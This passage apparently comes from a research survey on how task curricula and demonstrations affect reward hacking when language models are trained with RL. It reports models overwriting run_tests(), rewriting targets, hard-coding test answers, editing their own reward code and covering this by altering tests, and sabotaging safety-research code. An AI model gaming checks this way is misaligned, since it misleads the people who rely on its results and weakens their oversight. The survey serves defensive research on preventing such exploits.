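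### Simulating task orders before training

Testing many task orders with real training runs takes a lot of compute, and a single run of each is unreliable because onset varies so much. Deng and colleagues built SimHack, a simulator, to predict onset. They first recorded 325 training runs under 33 recipes, which produced more than 19 million rollouts and took about 9,000 GPU-hours. The runs used Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In 305 runs, the loophole was that the model could overwrite run_tests(). In the other 20, the prompt showed example tests whose answers the model could hard-code.

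SimHack doesn't simulate the neural network. For each training problem, it keeps the probabilities that a rollout will be correct, a hack or something else. A simulated step has four parts:

1. The curriculum determines which problems come up.
2. SimHack draws the outcome of each rollout at random from that problem's probabilities.
3. It gives each outcome an advantage, calculated as in GRPO.
4. It updates the probabilities of every problem, including those that didn't come up.

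The last part lets a hack on one puzzle encourage hacking on another. Let Δ be the amount by which training has changed the log-odds of a behaviour on a problem, relative to "something else". Leaving out a term that smooths the changes over time, the update is

Δ ← Δ + η (A · Δ + b)

where η follows the learning rate. A strengthens or weakens changes that have already happened, and b adds new ones. SimHack calculates both from the batch. For each problem and behaviour, it learns one set of numbers for how strongly reinforcing that behaviour affects other problems, and another for how strongly the behaviour responds to reinforcement elsewhere. It fits all these numbers to a few real "reference" runs.

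In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6B model with a single recipe. They then predicted onset on the 4B model for eight recipes that differed in problem order, learning rate and number of rollouts per problem. For each recipe, they compared 100 simulated runs with ten real ones. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the predicted ranking of the recipes had a correlation of 0.85 with the real one. Predictions from five real runs of the same recipe were less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67.

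The headline error slightly overstates SimHack's accuracy. If a run never reaches onset, Deng and colleagues record its last step as the onset. For the recipe with a lower learning rate, both methods have an error of exactly zero, which suggests that none of its runs reached onset. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9%, still lower than the 26.9% for the five real runs.

The forecasts also take a lot of compute. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for a single run of the 4B model. Estimating the starting probabilities for the run_tests() problems took 1,024 rollouts on each of 992 problems. The total is about a million rollouts, 20 times as many as a 200-step training run generates. A developer has to do this only once for each starting model, so the method makes sense for comparing many recipes.

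Deng and colleagues used SimHack to screen a collection of problem orders and then tested eight of them in real training. Four were simple baselines:

- a random order
- the problems with the most hacking first
- the problems with the least hacking first
- the easiest problems first

The other four were hand-made designs that did well in the simulations. On average, their real onset came 96.6% later than the baselines'. They also had 4.7% higher clean accuracy, which is the share of rollouts before onset that solve the problem without hacking. That gain is relative, for example from 20% to about 21%.

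Deng and colleagues show that order can nearly double the time to onset on these problems, but they don't describe the four designs, so other developers can't copy the orders or see what they have in common. They also compare against the average baseline, so the gain over the best baseline must be smaller.

SimHack can also identify individual problems from which hacking is likely to spread. In the runs with visible example tests, many rollouts passed the examples with code that was merely wrong. Clear hard-coding was much rarer, but it eventually took over. The top problem on SimHack's list is to count the ways to colour a grid. A typical hack returned the right answers for three particular grids and zero for all others. A developer with limited time for review could start with the problems high on this list, which a simple count of hacks might miss.

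Deng and colleagues also found that more rollouts per problem can make onset earlier. Larger groups are more likely to include a rare honest solution, as Plyusov and colleagues calculated, but they are also more likely to include a rare exploit.

### Why easier problems can help when easy-first ordering doesn't

The onset of exploitation came earlier with the easy-first order than with many of the alternatives. This is compatible with Wu and Tang's finding that easier problems kept Phi-4-mini honest, because Wu and Tang removed the hard problems, while the easy-first order only moved them to the end.

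If a policy solves half of its training problems 60% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, a randomly mixed batch of 256 rollouts contains about 90 honest successes. If the easy problems come first, the early batches contain about 154 and the late ones about 26. Wu and Tang's caps, which made the exploit appear earlier, allowed between 10 and 50. The late batches fall within that range, and by then the policy has had half the run to discover the exploit. Deng and colleagues suggest the same explanation, that correct rollouts become too rare late in training to compete with hacks.

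The example leaves out what the policy learns during training. Practice on easy problems should raise the success rate on hard ones, and if it raised the rate enough, the easy-first order would be safe. Apparently it didn't in Deng and colleagues' runs. Easy-first might work better in a longer run, or with a model that generalises better from easy problems to hard ones. Starting with the hard problems doesn't look promising, since the policy would face them when it is least able to solve them.

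None of these experiments shows that a curriculum prevented the exploit for good. The four selected orders in Deng and colleagues' experiment postponed it. Phi-4-mini's 200 honest steps on easier problems come closest to preventing it, but a reliable exploit would still earn more reward on average, so the softmax model predicts that it would eventually replace honest solutions. The exploit would stop earning more only if honest attempts succeeded nearly every time, and by then there would be nothing left to learn from the problems.

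A delay can still be useful, because a developer who expects exploitation to start at step 150 can stop at step 120 and keep the honest model, or use the extra time to look for the loophole. Removing the hard problems delays exploitation longer than reordering them does, but the policy then doesn't learn to solve them. The developer can add them back once someone has checked their scoring or the policy has improved.

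A policy that can tell hard problems from easy ones could learn to cheat only on the hard ones. An exploit rate averaged over all problems can hide this, and the policy might never reach onset if hard problems make up less than half of the batch. It is safer to track the exploit rate separately for each level of difficulty.

### Starting near the goal and working backwards

Many tasks are hard only because they are long. If success takes ten decisions in a row and the policy gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. A backward curriculum begins with the task almost finished. With nine decisions already made, the policy succeeds half the time and soon learns the last one. Training then starts one decision earlier, so the policy again has only one new decision to learn.

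*Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) automated this for simulated robots. The method needs one example of the finished state, such as a key fully inserted in a lock. It takes random actions from there to find nearby starting positions, and keeps those from which the policy succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time. As the policy improves, random actions from the kept positions lead to starts further away. The method solved tasks that training from starts spread over the whole space could not solve reliably, including fitting a ring on a peg and inserting a key.

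A backward curriculum has an advantage over a potential based on past rewards, which favours whatever has already succeeded, including exploits. The designer chooses the finished state, so the starting positions lead back from the intended result. They also let the agent succeed honestly often, which Wu and Tang's models did not do.

In a backward curriculum for a coding agent, the early tasks might be programs with only the last function missing. An agent that can overwrite the tests can do so just as easily on these tasks, but it gains less by cheating. If passing earns a reward of 1 and the agent completes the function honestly 90% of the time, a perfect exploit earns only 0.1 more on average. The difference grows as later tasks leave out more of the program and honest success becomes less likely, so the curriculum can also only delay the exploit.

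The automatic version counts exploits as successes if it measures success by the training reward. Suppose the policy solves the task honestly in 20% of attempts from some position and exploits the scoring in another 75%. The measured success rate is 95%, so the method treats the position as mastered and moves on to harder ones, where honest success is even rarer. Any curriculum that adjusts difficulty automatically can have this problem, so it should measure success with a check that the exploit can't pass.

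Developers can also take the starting points from a recorded demonstration, which requires a complete solution instead of just the finished state.

### Curricula that taught exploits

In some training setups, agents compete and each side's progress creates a new problem for the other, so nobody chooses the order of tasks. The best-known case is OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker and colleagues, 2019), in which teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps. Seekers earned reward when they could see a hider, and hiders earned reward when no seeker could see them.

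The hiders learned to block doorways with boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place before the seekers could move. After more than 100 million games, the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it across the floor to the shelter, which the researchers hadn't anticipated. This "box surfing" worked because the simulator let an agent push itself along while holding a box, even when its feet weren't on the ground.

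This resembles Wu and Tang's account. Once the hiders had locked the ramps, the seekers earned little by ordinary seeking, and exploiting a flaw in the physics became their easiest remaining way to earn reward. Competition created this scarcity of reward automatically. It also suppressed the exploit, because the hiders eventually responded by locking the boxes too. But a developer can't count on an opponent to do that, since a coding model, for example, has no opponent that loses when it overwrites the tests.

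In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained a language model on a curriculum of tasks that deliberately rewarded increasingly serious gaming. The first task rewarded flattering a user's political views. A later one rewarded altering a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. In the final test, which was not part of training, the model could edit the code that calculated its reward.

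After training on the full ladder, the model edited that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of them it also altered the tests that might have revealed the change. A model trained only to be helpful never edited the code in 100,000 trials. When the researchers retrained the model to behave well on the early tasks, it tampered less often but didn't stop.

Even a rate of 45 in 32,768, or 0.14%, could matter, because test tampering in *Steering RL Training* started at 0.09% and came to dominate the run. A curriculum of minor exploits could therefore make a serious one common enough for later training to amplify. Denison and colleagues didn't test whether training would amplify it, because they used their final task only for evaluation.

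Later work showed that the intermediate tasks were unnecessary. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave a model documents describing ways to cheat and then trained it on real coding environments where those methods worked. As the model learned to cheat on the tests, it also began to sabotage code meant for safety research. The model that Anthropic trained on hackable environments in 2026 is a more recent example. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which exploits learned in flawed environments carried over to new tasks and could spread from one model to others. The exploits also became more frequent as the models became more capable.

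The easiest problems are often the oldest and least carefully checked. If they contain loopholes, an easy-first curriculum begins by teaching the policy to exploit them. The first tasks therefore need at least as much checking as the last ones.

### How earlier tasks shape later goals

Designers of a good curriculum also hope that honest habits will persist. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied persistence in a much simpler setting. The researchers trained agents to move through small mazes towards an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They trained 12 agents on one object each and 96 agents on two objects in succession. They then placed every agent in mazes with two objects, often unfamiliar ones, and recorded which one it reached first.

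The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Three patterns stood out:

- Agents continued to value features of the first object after training on the second, even if the second object lacked them.
- If the two objects shared a feature, agents valued that feature more strongly.
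- The shared feature also limited how much agents came to value the new feature of the second object.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the features of the current goal until their sum reaches a target. Here is a simplified version, in which all values start at zero, the target is 1, and colour and shape share every increase equally:

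| Training order | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Black cross, then red ring | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After training on a red cross, the agent already gives a red ring half the target value because it is red. Only half remains to be learned, and the ring shape gets half of that. The agent therefore prefers whichever shape it trained on first.

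By analogy, a policy that has learned to value solving problems might have little left to learn from later tasks that reward both solving and cheating. Likewise, if a policy has learned to satisfy the checker by any means, those tasks might teach it little about solving problems. This lock-in would outlast the tasks that caused it.

Every maze goal gave the same reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether an early preference survives when an exploit gives a higher one. Brown and Young used only one random seed per agent, one type of network, and at most two training stages. A version of their model that ignores training order predicted the agents' choices almost as well as the full model. Order did affect those choices, but it accounted for only a small part of the differences between agents.

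### Variety helps the honest skill and perhaps reward-seeking too

Training on varied tasks can improve performance in unfamiliar environments. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares ways of spending a fixed training budget. One set of 64 software engineering environments contained only variants of a single "world", such as one code repository. Another set of 64 contained eight variants of each of eight worlds. The more varied set raised success in unfamiliar worlds from 18.0% to 26.1%.

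But variety may also favour a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring what makes some traits more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

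Suppose a policy is trained on 50,000 rollouts, split evenly across its environments. With ten environments, it gets 5,000 rollouts to learn each environment's particular skills, but with 1,000 environments it gets only 50. A habit of thinking about the grader could be useful in every environment, so the policy can still practice it in all 50,000 rollouts.

*Physics of RL* works out a toy version of this argument. In each environment, the policy can either use a skill specific to that environment or reason about reward, and practice in one environment partly carries over to similar ones. If reasoning about reward is more successful on average at the start, and carries over at least as well as the specific skills, then adding environments makes it more likely to dominate. With enough environments, it can dominate even if the policy uses it very rarely at first. According to the post, the same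 conclusions seem to hold when the policy trains on increasingly difficult environments instead of all of them at once.

The toy model's results depend heavily on its assumptions. Honest skills such as planning and debugging also carry over between environments, and in the toy model nothing the policy learns about a task directly helps it reason about reward. A policy that reasons about reward isn't necessarily cheating, because when the scoring is sound, the best way to score well is to do the task. Reward-seeking becomes an exploit where the scoring is flawed, and a policy that looks for what the grader rewards is probably more likely to find the flaws.

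The evidence so far is mixed on whether training produces reward-seekers. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different stages of one training run, that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers another. The later versions sided with the grader more often. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The two models had very different training, so the failed replication doesn't refute the original result. Neither experiment tested the prediction about task diversity, because neither varied how diverse the tasks were.

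Making training narrower in response would be a mistake, given the gain from 18.0% to 26.1%. A developer can vary the scoring as well as the tasks. If 1,000 environments share a test runner with a loophole, exploiting it works everywhere, as overwriting run_tests() did.

### Selecting tasks by honest success rate

Most of these findings suggest measuring how often the current policy solves each task honestly. A developer could use this rate as follows.

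1. **Measure honest success on every candidate task.** The per-prompt counts from the baseline measurement already give this rate, provided that the policy can't see or change the tests behind them. Eight attempts per task are enough for a rough sorting, but they will usually miss a success rate of 5%. With 64 attempts, this happens in about 4% of cases.

2. **Check the scoring of each task.** *LegoEnv* (2026), which describes a system for generating training environments, reports two simple tests. Replaying a known solution should earn the reward, and doing nothing should not. A third test is to submit known exploits, such as an overwritten test function.

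3. **Choose mostly tasks that the policy solves some of the time.** For its main training set, *LegoEnv* kept environments that a teacher model had solved in one to six of eight attempts, or 12.5% to 75%. Florensa and colleagues used 10% to 90%. The exact limits matter less than whose success they describe. A weaker policy may fail at tasks that its teacher often solves, so the developer should measure the policy itself.

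4. **Mix difficulties within each batch.** Set a minimum for the number of honest successes per batch, and add harder tasks only as fast as the policy's progress allows. In Wu and Tang's runs, limits of 50 or fewer honest rollouts out of 256 brought the exploit forward, so a developer might begin with a minimum of 75 or so. That number is a guess based on two small models and one loophole, and a trial run should test it.

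5. **Keep tasks that the policy never solves in a separate group.** *LegoEnv* included 220 environments that its teacher had never solved, out of 1,516, to encourage exploration. On such tasks an exploit may be the only thing that earns reward. If the loopholes are unknown, it is safer to leave most of these tasks out at first. The few that remain can serve as an alarm, since a sudden run of successes on tasks that used to be impossible deserves a look.

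6. **Look for suspicious behaviour that goes with reward.** *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) adapts the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the frequency of a gene. It tracks traits that the reward doesn't target, and finds that a trait's initial correlation with reward is associated with whether training later makes it more or less common. A developer can calculate this correlation for behaviours such as editing test files. It is best to do so separately for each level of difficulty, because the correlation may be close to zero on easy tasks and strong on hard ones.

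7. **Repeat the honest measurement during training.** The policy's success rates change, and tasks that were useful at the start may be solved every time by step 100. In *LegoEnv*, the pass rate on separate test tasks levelled off by about step 40 while the training reward kept rising. The paper attributes this to the policy fitting its training environments and doesn't report hacking, but a spreading exploit would produce the same pair of curves. The developer should read the rollouts before adding harder tasks.

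8. **Compare the chosen order with a random one, using several seeds for each.** Even five real runs with the same recipe gave Deng and colleagues a poor estimate of when onset would occur in the next five. If there are more than a handful of orders to compare, a simulator fitted to runs of a smaller model may cost less. It can only forecast exploits that someone has already identified and labelled in the reference runs.

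If the policy solves hardly any of the candidate tasks honestly often enough to learn from them, changing their order will not supply the honest reward it needs. The developer then needs easier versions of the tasks, or a starting policy that can already solve some of them.

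## Starting from demonstrations

A *demonstration* is a recorded solution to a task, written by a person or a stronger model. If the policy rarely solves its tasks honestly, demonstrations can supply the honest solutions it fails to find, but they can also supply exploits. In one experiment, having exploits as about 1% of the demonstrations was enough for reinforcement learning to turn an honest model into one that cheated on almost every problem.

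### Four ways to use a demonstration

The most common method is a warm start, in which supervised training makes each token of the demonstrations more likely, given the text before it. This raises the baseline rate of honest solutions. If the rate on a problem rises from 1% to 20%, the chance that a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one honest solution rises from 15% to 97%.

How long that head start lasts depends on the exploit as well. The three-behaviour model from earlier gives a rough idea, with average rewards of 0.8 for honest attempts, 1 for exploits and 0 for failures:

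| Mix of rollouts at the start | Training time until exploits match honest solutions |
|---|---|
| 10% honest, 1% exploit | 2,000 units |
| 50% honest, 1% exploit | 7,700 units |
| 50% honest, 0.1% exploit | 830,000 units |
| 50% honest, 5% exploit | 260 units |

Making honest attempts five times as common means the exploit takes about four times as long to appear. Also making the exploit ten times rarer delays it by another factor of 100. But a warm start that makes both five times as common causes the exploit to appear sooner, even though honest attempts still outnumber exploits by 10 to 1. These time units don't convert into training steps, and real networks are more complicated, but the comparison suggests that keeping exploits out of the demonstrations matters more than adding honest ones. Demonstrations can also make honest attempts more reliable. If they raise the average reward of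 honest attempts from 0.8 to 0.9, the time before the exploit appears increases from 7,700 units to about 35,000.

A developer can instead keep the demonstrations in use during reinforcement learning, by adding a supervised term to every update. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, describe earlier game-playing systems that worked this way. The term raises the probability of the honest solution even in steps where the policy never samples it. In the simple model, training then maximises

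average reward + λ · log(probability of the honest solution)

where λ is the weight on the demonstrations. Once failures have disappeared, the best honest share is λ divided by the exploit's extra reward, up to a maximum of 1. With an extra reward of 0.2, a weight of 0.1 holds the honest share at 50%, and a weight of 0.2 or more holds it at 100%. Mixing in demonstrations can therefore keep out a better-paid exploit for as long as the term stays in place, because it changes what training optimises. A language model complicates this. The term makes particular texts more likely on particular prompts, so the policy could stay honest on those prompts and cheat on others.

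The remaining two methods change where rollouts begin. In a game or a robot simulation, training can start each rollout from a state partway through the demonstration, so the policy only has to complete the rest. A language model's state is its text so far, so supplying the opening of a correct solution does the same thing.

Both methods work like the backward curriculum described earlier. Starting later in a demonstration leaves the policy fewer steps to get right, so honest successes become much more common. The policy's chance of success from the beginning of the task improves only as training moves the starting point back.

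The update should leave out the tokens supplied from the demonstration, because the policy didn't choose them. Group-relative training should also compare only rollouts with the same opening. Otherwise, a rollout that starts from nothing will get a negative advantage because its task was harder.

None of this removes the loophole. A model that receives the first half of a correct program can finish it properly and then add its own run_tests() at the end.

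### Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known success of part-way starts, on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, also produced a surprise of this kind. The player explores a series of chambers, collecting keys and avoiding traps. To reach the first key, the player has to climb down a ladder, swing down a rope, take a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. Random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps.

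Salimans and Chen recorded a single demonstration with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct their mistakes. The demonstration scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes of play. At first, every rollout began near the end of the demonstration. Whenever at least 20% of rollouts matched or beat the demonstrator's score on the remaining part, the algorithm moved the starting point slightly earlier, until the agent was playing from the beginning.

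They explain the gain with a toy problem in which an agent walks along a cliff of N positions. At each position, one action moves it forward and the other sends it over the edge. It gets a reward only at the last position. If the agent always starts at the first position, it needs on the order of 2ᴺ random steps to get its first reward. If training starts near the end and works backwards, the agent has to learn one new action at each of N positions, which takes about N steps each, or N² in total. For 20 positions, that is about 400 steps instead of about a million.

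The trained agent scored 74,500, while the best earlier system it was compared with scored 41,098. Training took two weeks on 128 GPUs. The agent collected more diamonds than the demonstrator and used a key that reappeared midway through the game to take a different route.

OpenAI has given conflicting explanations of that key. The notes to its code, *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration* (2018), describe it as "a flaw in the emulator", the program that imitates the Atari console. The paper by Salimans and Chen calls it a feature of the game that they hadn't known about, and explains that the key returned because enough time had passed. If the paper is right, the agent played in an unusual but legitimate way, and the often-repeated story that it exploited a bug is partly wrong. I would not use it as an example of cheating.

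Both accounts agree that every training rollout started from a state in the demonstration, and that the agent still found something the demonstrators had neither shown nor known about. The demonstration brought the agent close to a good route, and the score determined where it went from there. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), which announced the result, presents this freedom to depart from the demonstration as an advantage over imitation, since a demonstrator may play badly, but it also lets an agent leave an honest route for a nearby exploit.

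The method was also fragile. Some runs never converged, and the successful one needed a restart from a checkpoint halfway through. The method didn't reach expert level on two other games, *Gravitar* and *Pitfall*. When the game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, the average score in *Montezuma's Revenge* fell to 10,000.

Starting part-way through a demonstration also requires a simulator that can begin from any chosen state. *Go Explore* (2018) points out that Go-Explore, a later system for the same game, had the same requirement because it reused the backward method. A language model's state is easy to restore when it is only text, but a coding agent also needs its files and running programs restored.

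### When the demonstrations contain exploits

*Countdown-Code*, which appeared in March 2026, is the most informative experiment on warm starts and cheating. In each problem, the model must write an arithmetic expression that uses every given number once and equals a target. It receives two files, one for its answer and one with the test, and returns edited versions of both. The training reward depends on whether the returned test passes, with a small addition for correct formatting. A separate true reward, not used in training, depends on whether the expression solves the original problem. An exploit is a response that passes the test without solving the problem.

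The model can do that in two obvious ways, by rewriting the test so that it always passes or by changing the problem. One model had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. After several failed attempts, it calculated that 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and changed the target to 175.

The researchers first applied reinforcement learning to eight models without a warm start. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to exploit the test. The other six got better at the arithmetic, although the same loophole was available to them.

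They then prepared a warm start in the usual way. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were exploits, because o4-mini sometimes cheated, without being asked to, when it couldn't find an answer. The filter couldn't catch the exploits because they passed the test.

After supervised training on this set, the models' exploit rates were still close to zero. Reinforcement learning then raised them sharply in several models that had previously stayed honest, often within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90% during training. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct exploited the test in 96.3% of its answers when it always chose the most likely token, and in 85.0% when it sampled normally. Its true reward fell as the exploit spread, so it was exploiting the test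 on problems it could have solved honestly.

The demonstrations also influenced which exploit became dominant. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had the warm start, cheated almost entirely by rewriting the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which found its exploit through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target and never the test.

Some models resisted. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. To find out whether a larger dose would change this, the researchers gave three small models 2,000 demonstrations each and varied the share of exploits:

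| Model | Exploit rate after training, 5% of demonstrations exploits | Same, 10% or 20% exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | About 80% | About 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | About 19% | About 45% to 52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | About 40% | About 45% to 52% |

In all three models, the exploit also took hold later with a 5% share than with the higher shares. *Countdown-Code* concludes that the share of exploits matters, not the size of the dataset. The table alone can't separate the share from the number of exploits, because every arm had 2,000 demonstrations, so the two rise together. In the first experiment, however, Llama-3.2-3B was trained on about 190 exploits and stayed below 20%, while in the 5% arm it was trained on only 100 and reached about 80%. So the share probably matters more than the count, though the larger dataset may simply have taught the model more honest arithmetic.

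The cheating carried over to other programming tasks. The researchers measured how many of the answers that passed the visible tests were cheating on HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems. The share rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after both stages for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. These models mostly hard-coded the expected answers, which they had not practised in the number puzzles, so they seem to have learned something more general than one trick. A language model judged which answers were cheating, and its agreement with human judges was moderate to good.

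### Do clean demonstrations keep exploits away?

The researchers tested a clean warm start by removing every exploit from the demonstrations, repeating the supervised training on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and running the same reinforcement learning. The exploit rate stayed near zero throughout the run. By the end, the model solved about 78% of the problems, more than with any other countermeasure they tried.

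This is strong evidence that the 190 exploits caused the cheating. It is much weaker evidence that honest demonstrations protect a model, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also stayed honest without demonstrations. A more useful test would be to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on the clean set first, since both found exploits through reinforcement learning alone. If they then stayed honest, that could be attributed to the demonstrations. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether a clean warm start prevents an exploit that training would otherwise discover, delays it, or does neither.

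*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) offers tentative evidence in favour of longer warm starts. It reports reward hacking when reinforcement learning began from a model with no supervised training, or from an early checkpoint of that training. In its example, the reward kept rising while the success rate stagnated or stayed low. However, this is a brief illustration in an appendix, with no figure for how often the hacking happened. The paper also reports that reinforcement learning hardly converged without supervised training, because the untrained model followed instructions too poorly to earn reward. Such a model has few honest successes to compete with an exploit, which fits what Wu and Tang found on hard problems.

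A correct final answer may not be enough to make a demonstration clean. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout found that supervised training on honest outcomes still made a model more likely to cheat. The model first wrote solutions under instructions that encouraged hacking. The researchers then threw away the hacks, removed the instructions and trained the model on the remaining solutions. These were honest, but the reasoning that led to them often had an odd emphasis. Although most of the reasoning traces looked innocent, half mentioned a test case and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, according to an analysis added to the paper.

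This set-up is unusual, since few developers would ask for hacks while collecting honest demonstrations, but something milder could happen by accident. A teacher model trained in a flawed environment may think a lot about the tests even when it solves the problem properly, and a student can learn that way of thinking along with the solution.

The best results come from keeping a model close to its original behaviour during reinforcement learning. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the run_tests() loophole with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before each question) that told it to act as a programmer. They added a penalty for drifting from the original model, but measured the drift only on answers written without that system prompt. Under the training prompt, the final hacking rate was 49.8% with ordinary GRPO and 0.2% with their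 version. Accuracy rose from 38.0% before training to 45.4% with ordinary GRPO and 44.2% with their version, though it varied by several points between runs.

Their penalty uses no demonstrations, but in supervised training the researchers got a similar effect by mixing in the original model's own answers. They taught Qwen3-4B to cheat under one system prompt and measured how often it cheated under others. Adding the original model's answers cut the rate under other prompts from 69.5% to 9.2%, but the model still cheated 85.1% of the time under the prompt used to teach cheating. This suggests that honest examples can confine an exploit without removing it, at least when other examples teach the exploit directly.

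These results fit the simple model fairly well. A supervised or similar term that stays on can suppress an exploit for a whole run. A warm start that ends before reinforcement learning begins gives protection that should wear off if the exploit earns more reward than the honest solution. These expectations can guide planning even if the model's exact delays are wrong.

### Which demonstrated behaviour training amplifies

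A set of demonstrations usually contains several kinds of solution, and it would help to know in advance which of them reinforcement learning will favour. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) studied this by training small models from scratch, so that the researchers knew everything in the training text. That text included three sets of worked mathematics problems in recognisable formats. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 use two styles of computer code, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary language. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on school-level word problems and counted how often the models used each format.

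In nearly every run, one format took over within the first pass through the problems, and accuracy rose most at the same time. Usually the winner was the format with the highest accuracy at the start. Two results show why a developer can't rely on that:

- A model with 150 million parameters began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style. TinyGSM won, despite being rarer. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the original training text, the starting shares were about the same, but this time OpenMathInstruct1 won. It had been the less accurate format, and the model finished with lower accuracy than before.
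- A model with one billion parameters, trained on a mixture of all three formats, settled on ordinary language. That had been its rarest format, and TinyGSM had been its most accurate. A smaller model trained on the same mixture chose TinyGSM.

The simple model would have predicted only some of these winners. It treats each behaviour as separate, but the formats share weights in a network, and one may improve faster than another once training starts. All the formats were honest, so *Echo Chamber* doesn't show how an exploit would fare against them. But its results are a good reason to distrust a forecast based only on baseline rates and starting accuracy, or on a pilot run with a much smaller model.

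Model families also differ in how far a demonstrated exploit spreads. EleutherAI tried to get Qwen 3 models to hack by varying the types of exploit and the training settings, and by giving the models feedback on a first attempt. In one typical run, measured hacking rose about a fifth as fast as the reward, and many of the apparent hacks were honest programs with bugs that a weak test had missed. The models did little hacking unless they were explicitly asked to look for exploits.

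EleutherAI then trained four models on 371 demonstrations of cheating, covering 13 types of exploit, and tested them on 13 other types. When asked to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35% of them. But GPT-OSS 20B was much more likely to cheat without being asked, doing so in about 25% of cases, compared with fewer than 5% for Qwen 3 32B.

This is compatible with *Countdown-Code*, in which Qwen3-8B went on to cheat on most problems after seeing very few exploits. The number puzzles all share one loophole, as the run_tests() tasks do, whereas EleutherAI's evaluation required a type of exploit that no demonstration had shown. A developer using a Qwen model might therefore worry most about demonstrations of exploits that the training tasks share, while one using GPT-OSS might worry about any demonstrated exploit. This advice is based on a handful of models, and something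 other than model family may explain the difference.

### Demonstrations as a source of shaping

Demonstrations can also provide a reward for each token, which saves the developer from writing one by hand. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, start from the view that supervised training implicitly learns a reward that would explain the demonstrations. Call it r. If V(s) is the value that the trained model implicitly assigns to state s, and s′ is the state after token a, then

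log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

where π is the policy after the warm start. The last two terms are potential-based shaping, with V as the potential and no discounting. V is also zero at the end of an answer, as the theorem requires, so the model's own log-probabilities are a shaped version of r.

There is a practical problem. Log-probabilities are never positive, so each extra token can only lower the total, and a policy trained on them learns to write very short answers. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability from a checkpoint saved halfway through the supervised training:

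reward for a token = log π(a | s) − log π_half(a | s)

A token gets a positive reward if the second half of training made it more likely. In one example, a worker earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate for five hours of overtime, for a total of $460. The researchers changed the overtime rate in the solution to 2.2 times the regular rate. The reward dropped at the wrong digit and changed little elsewhere. An outcome reward would only have marked the whole answer as wrong.

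With 100,000 demonstrations and four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method improved on supervised training alone in tests of instruction following. Those tests had no planted loopholes, so the method's effect on exploits has to be inferred.

The theorem about potential-based shaping guarantees that the best policy stays the same under r, the reward that the demonstrations imply, but not under the developer's training reward. Adding these token rewards to a flawed training reward can therefore change the ranking and put the honest solution ahead. Whether it does depends on the demonstrations. Suppose the token that opens a new run_tests() function had a probability of 1 in 1,000 at the halfway checkpoint. If clean demonstrations reduce that to 1 in 10,000, the token's reward is -2.3. If contaminated ones raise it to 1 in 100, the reward is +2.3. If the second half of the training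 leaves the probability unchanged, the reward is zero and doesn't discourage the exploit, however rare it was in the demonstrations.

### Checking demonstrations

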